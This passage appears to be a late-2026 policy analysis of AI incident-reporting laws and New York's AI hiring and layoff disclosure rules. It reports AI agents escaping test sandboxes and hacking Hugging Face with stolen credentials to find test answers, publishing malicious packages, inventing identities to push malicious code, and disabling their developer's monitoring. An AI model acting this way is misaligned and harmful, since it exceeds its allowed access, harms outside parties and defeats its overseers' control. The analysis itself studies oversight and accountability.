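New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies most of SB 53, including its definitions of a critical safety incident and a catastrophic risk. An event that falls below California's threshold will therefore usually fall below New York's. The laws differ in their reporting deadlines and fines. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, New York gives developers 72 hours to report, counted from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that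 one has. SB 53 counts from when the developer "discovers" an incident but does not define "discovers," so a company could argue that it had discovered nothing until its internal investigation ended, an argument that would be harder to make in New York.

Illinois SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups it with California's SB 53 and other state bills. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records might find an incident that the company had not reported, whereas California assigns no one to look for such incidents.

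The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold and much higher fines. It imposes separate reporting duties for the most powerful general-purpose models (those with "systemic risk") and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In both cases, a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

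| Rule | Applies from | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
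| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | 15 days, 10 days for a death, 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure | The same, for most of a provider's duties |

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the dates for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). For general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) defines "without undue delay" as two to fifteen days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million in the EU for a failure that would cost it at most $1 million in California.

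### Why the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold

For an internal evaluation of how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the open internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that fetched software from outside, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, apparently because they reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

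The incident does not fit the weights category. The agents got into servers and databases, but there is no sign that they took or altered the weights of a frontier model. The category also requires that someone was hurt, and nobody was hurt in this incident.

The incident does not appear to meet the law's definition of catastrophic harm, although it involved two kinds of conduct the definition mentions, cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The definition also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, and no published account puts the damage near $1 billion.

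OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but California's SB 53 makes loss of control reportable only when it kills or injures someone. When the governor signed the law, Winshell (2025) pointed out in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that a hacking incident would be reportable only if it caused physical harm.

OpenAI might have had a duty to report only under the deception category. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED wrote that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring hacking and had not asked its models to leave the sandbox, so a lawyer arguing for a duty to report could get past the exclusion. The lawyer would have more trouble showing that the agents had used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI rather than exploiting a flaw it didn't know about. *Deviant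 Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes how the agents turned a software repository into a message board for each other, which broke the rules but wasn't obviously a deception. The lawyer would also have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

California considered the intrusion to be below the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

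Even a clear duty to report would have taken effect late, because OpenAI learned what its agents had done only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. California's attorney general alleges that for weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping the test environment. SB 53 has no penalty for missing such signs, because its reporting deadline runs from discovery. Ford was in a similar position because its cars sent it no notice when their air bags opened.

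OpenAI may have filed a confidential report anyway, to be safe. By the first section's arithmetic, a possible $1 million fine justifies a $5,000 filing about an already public event even if the law has only a 0.5% chance of applying. Filing may cost much more than $5,000, though, because the developer has to state why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a company that expects lawsuits may not want to put that in writing. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, which doesn't settle whether it filed a report.

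European law might have covered the incident more easily, since the Code of Practice mentions cyberattacks. But the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and it's unclear how far the duty to report incidents extends to a model that a company is still testing.

### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the incident, announcing on July 16 that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to run code on its systems and had taken more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. The company said this matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been expecting.

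On July 20 OpenAI disclosed a different incident, in which a pre-release model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) recounts that the next day OpenAI announced that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, in what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". The two companies' announcements were five days apart, so if OpenAI learned of its role around July 16, it would have met SB 53's 15-day deadline if one had applied, but perhaps not New York's 72-hour deadline.

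Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models reached real systems during hacking exercises, believing they had no internet access. In one, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed. Meta's systems had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' production systems. Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, reported that SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either.

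The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access during its own evaluations between July 25 and 28. It reported that agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Some created fake identities to try to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. An independent laboratory found that agents had behaved in similar ways since March, probing public data providers for security weaknesses when ordinary requests for data failed.

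Journalists uncovered at least one incident that no developer had announced. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May case in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website.

### Why developers disclosed without a clear duty

OpenAI had little chance of keeping the Hugging Face intrusion secret. Hugging Face had announced the attack, held the technical evidence and had strong reason to find out who was responsible. The FBI also knew about the attack before OpenAI did, according to Reuters reporting in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In the first section's inequality, the detection probability was close to 1, so disclosure was in OpenAI's interest even without a fine. Going public within days also let OpenAI explain the attack before anyone else could.

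The German case fits this explanation because no victim had publicly named OpenAI, and OpenAI had said nothing for about four months. But OpenAI may not have known about the hijacking either, in which case its silence is weak evidence about whether it was willing to disclose. The sandbox escape that OpenAI disclosed on July 20 fits less well because no company had been harmed and could speak up, although anyone might have noticed a post on GitHub.

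Peer behaviour probably mattered more for Anthropic and Meta. Once OpenAI had admitted that its agents had attacked another company, admitting something smaller would attract less attention, and companies that kept quiet risked looking evasive if the facts came out later. But this pressure didn't work on everyone at once. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers had disclosed nothing similar, and that this didn't mean nothing had happened. Peer behaviour also doesn't explain OpenAI's own announcement, unless Anthropic's disclosure in April that its Mythos model had escaped a sandbox had already made such admissions easier.

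Expected litigation explains the first announcements less well than it explains what followed. On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that they also told the company to preserve all material about the intrusion and said it might have broken consumer-protection law. Alabama and California opened formal investigations the same month. A company in that position has a reason to publish its own account early, because courts can force it to hand over internal records. But it also knows that lawyers will quote whatever it publishes. Litigation can therefore encourage a company to describe an incident that is already public while making it more cautious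 about disclosing others.

The UK institute's disclosure is the best evidence for the influence of norms. The institute had no product to protect, no duty under SB 53 and no seriously injured victim, yet it published an account of how its own tests went wrong. Researchers at the companies may also believe that other developers need to know about such failures. Anthropic included details it could have left out of a purely defensive announcement, such as the 15 computers that installed the malicious package. OpenAI says it has since created a framework for identifying and disclosing misalignment, which is when a model departs from its instructions or goals.

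Disclosure may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. The Business Insider journalist Pranav Dixit suggested that the company could present its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. If a dangerous model impresses some customers and investors, disclosing an incident hurts the developer less and might even help it.

The public incidents can't separate these explanations, because nearly all of them had an outside victim or left traces that outsiders could find. Cases that only the developer knew about would be more informative.

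### More than 80 losses of control

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office sued the company on November 16. Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

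For comparison, Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, searched for public reports of agents that exceeded, or tried to exceed, their operators' limits, and found 22 across all developers and evaluators from January 2025 to late September 2026. OpenAI's private count alone is almost four times as large, though the two numbers don't measure the same thing. One public report can describe several incidents, and some of OpenAI's 80 may have been trivial, such as an agent reaching a website it wasn't supposed to visit.

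According to Bonta, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms. If so, OpenAI had told some outsiders about incidents, probably including the organizations its agents had affected, but may not have told the public or the state. That would fit the idea that incidents get disclosed because a victim knows about them.

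OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. The company also said the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. The statement, as quoted by Boone and Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, does not dispute the number. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the state has an interest in making OpenAI's answers look as thin as possible.

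It's unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report any of the 80 incidents. Most would fall below the threshold for the same reason as the Hugging Face intrusion. A discovery that OpenAI disclosed in early October is more likely to have been reportable: agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because these agents were doing internal work, the exclusion for evaluations might not apply, and disabling a monitor comes closer to subverting the developer's controls than anything reported about July. The public has no way to know whether OpenAI reported this discovery to the Office of Emergency Services.

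The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, so it doesn't depend on any of the above. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and that its testing endangers everyone with a computer connected to the internet. SB 53 has two other provisions that sound similar, which forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. These provisions deal only with catastrophic risk, allow a defence for reasonable statements made in good faith, and carry no remedy except a fine.

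The older laws give the state more remedies. Bonta is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only about $200,000 per defendant. But California courts can count violations by the number of people misled, and OpenAI has so many users that the total could far exceed SB 53's $1 million.

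The state's lawsuit against OpenAI may discourage other developers from monitoring for incidents and making public assurances about safety. The state cites 80 incidents in the opening pages because OpenAI counted them and gave it the number. A developer with worse monitoring would have had fewer to report. The suit also relies on OpenAI's public assurances about sandboxes and monitoring, and a company that had made no such promises would be harder to accuse of deception. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of overlooking warning signs, so a developer that deliberately limits its monitoring could face the same charge. The effect on other developers will depend largely on whether the court treats poor monitoring as a violation in itself.

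### Complaints under SB 53 itself

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It said that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The accusation did not involve an incident, but SB 53 also legally requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks, with the same maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

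OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models at that level. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, an ability its tests suggested the model lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

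Whichever side is right, the dispute shows a weakness in fining companies for breaking their own promises. OpenAI's defence depends on what its own framework left unclear. A developer that wants to avoid fines now has a reason to write vaguer commitments.

The Midas Project made a second accusation in September. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the group said the company had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

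Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the February complaint. As of early December 2026, the state does not appear to have announced a fine or a lawsuit under SB 53, and no critical safety incident report has become public. The first annual summary from the Office of Emergency Services, due from January 2027, should give some idea of how many reports developers have filed. But the law covers so few companies that the office may have to omit a lot of detail to keep them anonymous.

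### OpenAI's proposal to widen the law

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed an earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and supported SB 53 only after he had signed it.

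OpenAI proposed that the law cover models during training and evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly qualify under this definition, even without injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Several other incidents from 2026 might not. The model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub doesn't seem to have broken into anything. The agents that invented identities to fool a software maintainer were trying to get malicious code accepted, which needn't involve anyone's confidential information. Agents that disable OpenAI's own monitoring affect no third party, though they may be the clearest warning of a model that its developer can't control. OpenAI's definition would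 therefore mostly add incidents that already have a victim who might speak up.

The duty to monitor could matter more, because SB 53 does not currently penalize a developer for lacking the means to discover an incident. But the state would have to judge whether the monitoring was adequate, and LawAI doubts that the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general have enough expertise to do that yet.

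Calvin welcomed the proposal, saying that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. He also found it "a little funny" that OpenAI described itself as a supporter of SB 53. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

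The request reached California in the last days of its legislative session. In November, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53, that the state still had to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents. In Congress, a bill called FRONTIER would set a 72-hour deadline and, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, would make three of its four kinds of incident reportable even if they caused no harm.

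## New York's disclosure rules for AI in hiring and layoffs

New York has two disclosure rules for employers that use AI. Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools and to tell applicants about the tools. Since March 2025, the form that employers in New York State file before a mass layoff has included a checkbox for automation. An employer can avoid either disclosure by deciding that the rule doesn't cover what it does.

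Few employers have disclosed anything under either rule. Researchers who searched for disclosures by 391 employers found 18 audits, and none of the more than 160 employers that had filed layoff notices by early 2026 had named automation. Both rules make it hard to tell whether an employer is hiding its use of AI or had nothing to disclose.

### What Local Law 144 requires

An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must pay an independent auditor to test the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

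The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 21/30, or 0.7. As a rule of thumb, federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination worth investigating. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 complies by publishing that figure. But the published figure may help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case under other laws.

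Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the main study of the law, points out that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. If it means one tool, an employer can owe at most $547,500 a year for each tool. A discrimination case can cost much more than that. Whether an employer publishes a bad audit therefore depends heavily on p, the probability that it would be caught if it didn't.

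### How an employer can decide that its tool doesn't count

The law covers a tool only if it serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the department's rules, that means one of three things:

- the employer relies only on the tool's score, label or ranking
- the employer gives the tool's output more weight than any other single criterion
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, including by a person.

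All three depend on how the employer uses the software. Suppose two employers buy the same program, which scores résumés from 0 to 100. One interviews the top scorers, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30% of the weight and gives work experience and a recruiter's rating 35% each. Because both of those count for more than the software's score, this employer can conclude that the law doesn't apply.

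The software's score can still decide who gets the job. If it counts for 30 percent of the total, a candidate with 75 for experience, 75 from the recruiter and 60 from the software gets 70.5. She loses to a candidate with 70, 70 and 90, who gets 76, even though she scored higher on experience and with the recruiter. Her lawyer might argue that the software overruled those two criteria, but she would first have to find out how the employer weights them, and the employer is not required to tell her.

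The employer decides for itself whether its tool falls under the law, and Wright and colleagues note that there is no formal way to challenge that decision. An employer that decides its tool is not covered never has to pay anyone to calculate the impact ratios, so it remains ignorant of them. In other settings, a company that avoids looking for a problem risks being accused of wilful blindness, but here the employer can argue that the law's definition gave it no reason to look.

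Some employers may not know whether they use a covered tool. Most lease their software from vendors and can't see how it works, and a recruiter may run résumés through a chatbot without telling anyone.

### What 155 investigators found

In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a determined job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers. They ended up with audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

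It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of employers broke the law. The study shows why nobody can say that, by listing seven reasons why a search might find nothing:

- The employer doesn't use a hiring tool of this kind.
- It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
- It uses one and has decided that the law doesn't cover it.
- It accepts that the law applies and is still waiting for an auditor.
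- It has an audit and has decided not to publish it.
- It sends its notice to applicants by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that uses no tool, which is legal, from one that paid for an audit and illegally withheld the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't calculate how many don't because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

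The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that go only to applicants. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, two supplied audits that the students hadn't found. The data also date from the law's first months, when some employers might still have been looking for an auditor.

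The published audits are better evidence of concealment than the missing ones. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that showed two ratios below 0.8 and didn't answer when the researchers asked about it. This evidence consists of auditors' recollections and one unexplained deletion, so it can't show how common concealment is. But it is consistent with employers' incentive to publish good results and withhold bad ones.

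### Did employers stop using AI or describe it differently?

The model by Wu and colleagues in the first section predicts that a penalty for hiding AI use will lead some people to disclose it and others to stop using it. When a rule lets employers decide whether their own tools are covered, they can also keep using a tool and classify it as something the rule doesn't cover. These three responses affect applicants very differently, and the evidence for each may be too limited to satisfy the law's critics or its defenders.

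The evidence that employers stopped using AI consists of a few statements. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but has chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. If that is true, the company did limit its use of AI, but nobody outside the company has checked. The employer that took down its bad audit may be another case, since it might have stopped using the tool when it removed the report.

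More employers appear to have relied on the law's definition of a covered tool. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, though some of the 23 may never have used a hiring tool. The employers' own documents provide clearer examples. One employer published a bias audit under a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the tool wasn't covered. Others posted statements that they don't rely "solely" on automated tools, but the law also covers a tool that outweighs every other criterion. Those employers were evidently using some kind of tool and describing it in a way that they thought put it outside the law.

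An employer might also take a middle course, keeping the software but cutting its weight from 50% to 30% and giving the difference to human reviewers. If the recruiters then decide more, the law has reduced the influence of AI without producing any disclosure. If they see the software's score first and mostly go along with it, its influence is little changed despite the lower official weight. To tell which has happened, someone would have to compare the software's rankings with the final decisions before and after the change, and the law doesn't make employers keep or publish those records.

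Wright and colleagues recommend defining covered tools by what they produce. Any system that turns an applicant's data into a score or ranking would need an audit, no matter how little weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers could then avoid the audit only by giving up the tool. But the city would also require audits of tools that barely affect hiring, and some employers might drop harmless ones to avoid the expense.

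### How the city enforces the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its disclosure rules for AI in hiring "ineffective" in a review covering July 2023 to June 2025.

The department relies mainly on complaints, and it had received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post by a technology vendor. Rejected applicants who don't know that software scored them have little reason to complain. Even those who suspected it would have struggled to reach the department. The auditors made 12 test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and only three were routed correctly. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that on one call, the operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer.

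The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These included weaknesses in the audits' data and methods, doubts about whether the companies' auditors were independent, and problems with how companies had posted the results. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

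These figures allow a rough estimate of the risk to an employer. If a quarter of complaints reach the department and it spots one violation in 17, a valid complaint leads to a finding about 1.5% of the time. Even the theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 for a year would have an expected cost of about $8,000, and only if someone had complained about the employer. The estimate could easily be too low, because the 17 were only potential violations and the department may investigate a complaint more carefully than it reviewed those documents. But the chance of a finding would have to be many times higher before the fine mattered much compared with the risk of a discrimination suit.

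The 32 companies in the review came from lists that the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies with published audits. An employer that posted nothing could not have been included, so the department was looking for mistakes only among employers that had posted audits. Tesla's late crash reports similarly drew a federal audit. An employer's lawyer could reasonably conclude that posting an imperfect audit is riskier than posting none.

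Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to start its own investigations. The comptroller's auditors disagreed, saying that the law permits proactive enforcement but the city rarely attempts it. They suggested searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for employers and vendors, which could identify companies that had never posted anything.

The department accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office, and interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. It cited limited resources and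 said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Given how the law works, one would expect a lack of such evidence whether or not employers comply.

Law firms and vendors told clients to expect tougher enforcement in 2026. As of early December, the city does not appear to have announced a fine or any other case under the law since the audit.

### The checkbox on layoff notices

New York State's rule is much simpler. Its Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with 50 or more full-time workers in New York to notify the state at least 90 days before a mass layoff. According to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, this requirement covers layoffs of at least 25 full-time workers who make up a third of a site's workforce, or of 250 in total.

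In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's Department of Labor to collect data on automation through layoff notices. In March the department added a checkbox to the form for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology.

The most exact count available, in Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*, covers nearly the first year. The state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting almost 28,300 workers, and none gave AI as a reason. The filers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had talked about adopting AI, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). The number of notices citing AI was still zero in May 2026. Giella (2026), in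 *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reported the same on December 3, but she was describing "the year since" the change and may have been relying on the spring figures. The press does not seem to have published a newer count of filers.

New York's WARN Act sets a civil penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to comply with its filing requirements. The penalty plainly covers an employer that lays off 300 people without telling the state, but it's much less clear that it covers one that files on time and leaves the automation question blank. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) points out that employers may wonder whether the question is mandatory, because the legislature never amended the act to mention automation. The state also has not defined "technological innovation or automation."

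The New York Department of Labor does not appear to have published any method for checking companies' answers. It could compare a notice with what the company told investors, or ask which tasks had disappeared and who or what now does them. Without such checks, the chance of detecting a false answer is close to zero unless a worker or a union speaks up, so the size of the fine has little effect.

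### Why nobody has ticked the box

Employers have obvious reasons to conceal AI's role in layoffs, since ticking the box invites headlines, trouble with unions and anger from the remaining staff, and brings no benefit. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified employers' reluctance to admit such layoffs as an obstacle before the box existed. But even Amazon, the apparent best example, may not have concealed anything. Its chief executive wrote in 2025 that the company expected generative AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce", in a passage that NYC Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated* quotes, but he was predicting what would happen over "the next few years". Amazon could have expected this and still been right that a particular round of layoffs had other causes.

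Some employers probably leave the box empty because they are unsure what caused the layoffs. Say a bank cuts 100 jobs in customer support after a weak year, and a chatbot installed the previous spring now answers a third of the queries. Without the chatbot, the bank might have cut 70 jobs, or cut the same number and let waiting times grow. Its managers may not know which. Employers usually give reasons such as economic conditions, a lost contract, bankruptcy or relocation, and any of these can be true at the same time as automation. According to National Law Review, employers may also not know whether the question covers a contributing cause or only a sole cause. An employer that is unsure loses nothing by answering as if only a sole cause counts.

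The layoffs may also have had little to do with AI. In August 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed businesses in and around the city, and its blog, Liberty Street Economics, reported that AI use had risen notably but that very few firms had laid anyone off because of it. Retraining was more common, and some firms were hiring less. A company answering a central bank's survey has less to fear from publicity than one filing a public notice, so these results make it more plausible that companies left the boxes empty because AI hadn't caused their layoffs.

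If automation had contributed to layoffs at 5% of the 162 employers and all of them had answered honestly, the chance of seeing no ticks would be about 1 in 4,000. If the true share was 1%, the chance would be about 20%. So the first year's zero is compatible with complete honesty only if AI contributed to layoffs at very few of these employers, on the order of 1 or 2%, which the survey makes believable for 2025.

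If New York's total is still zero, low use of AI is no longer a good explanation by itself. By the end of November 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas had counted 142,393 announced US job cuts that companies attributed to AI, or 21% of all cuts, compared with 54,694 at the same point in 2025, according to Giella. The tally counts jobs rather than employers, so a few very large companies could account for much of it. Still, most of those announcements came after the count of 162 employers.

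But Challenger's figures depend on what companies choose to say, and companies have reasons to exaggerate too. Investors may be happier to hear that AI has made staff unnecessary than that sales are falling. In early 2024, the chief executive of the delivery company UPS said that new technologies including AI had helped make its largest-ever layoffs possible. Within days, a spokesperson said that AI was not replacing workers. Fortune (2024) called this an "AI two-step". In October 2026, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported doubts that AI had caused the cuts attributed to it.

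The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who posts as random walker, treats New York's record as evidence of this "AI-washing". On his reading, companies credit AI for layoffs when they risk little by saying so, and stop when they face the same question in a legal filing. His argument would be stronger if a false answer on the form carried a clear penalty. Companies also risk little by leaving the box empty, so the form doesn't show whether their public statements or their filings are true.

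Statements in annual reports are better evidence, since a company can face liability for misleading its investors. Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* quotes Oracle's latest annual report, which says that deploying AI has "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". A New York notice from Oracle that covered the same cuts but left the box empty would contradict that statement. No such contradiction seems to have come to light for any company. Until one does, the best explanation for the first year's record is probably that there were few AI layoffs and the form's question is vague. Some companies may also be concealing AI layoffs, which the form can't detect.

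None of this shows that employers changed how they use AI, although one company said it had given up its tools in New York City because of Local Law 144. The checkbox requires employers to change only how they describe a layoff.

The threshold also excludes smaller layoffs. In July 2026, a nurses' union blamed AI for 12 layoffs at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx (TechSpot, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, 2026). Layoffs of fewer than 25 people don't require a notice, so the hospital would have had no box to tick. Companies also don't file anything when they stop replacing people who leave, even though the New York Fed's survey suggests that AI affects hiring more than it causes layoffs.

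### Bills that would widen the duty

The AI Labor Information Act would cover both those gaps. New York's legislature passed it in June 2026, 38 to 22 in the Senate and 105 to 35 in the Assembly, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Businesses operating in the state would report to the Department of Labor by March 1 each year if they have more than 50 employees or are publicly traded. They would estimate how many workers they had displaced or hired "in whole or in part" because of AI, how many had their hours cut or increased for the same reason, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. They would also describe why they use AI and how people oversee it. The state would publish only combined figures, by industry, region and size of business.

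Partial causes clearly count under the bill's wording, which settles one of the doubts about the checkbox. The bill would also require companies with no AI layoffs to file, so the state could identify missing reports by checking those it received against its list of employers. The crash-reporting order for automated cars lost a similar check when NHTSA stopped requiring companies to confirm that they had had no crashes.

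The penalty for failing to report is up to $500 a day, the same as in the WARN Act, and one senator objected to it during the debate. But a business would have 90 days to comply after the state notified it of a violation, according to Lin's report for the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia (2026). A company could therefore ignore the duty until notified, file within the 90 days and pay nothing. The fine may also do little about a company that files on time but enters a zero. Many companies will probably report low estimates, though confidentiality might make some more candid than they are on a public layoff notice.

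On August 27, the bill's sponsors and several unions were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate press release *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). She does not appear to have announced a decision since.

A harsher New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, has not passed. It would apply to employers with 50 or more full-time workers in the state that eliminate positions or greatly reduce hours wholly or substantially because of AI or other automation. They would have to notify the workers, describe the tasks to be automated and name the vendor. Affected workers would get a 90-day transition with continued work or equivalent wages, or a place in a retraining programme. Wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day, and violators could also owe back pay and lose state grants and tax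 incentives for five years.

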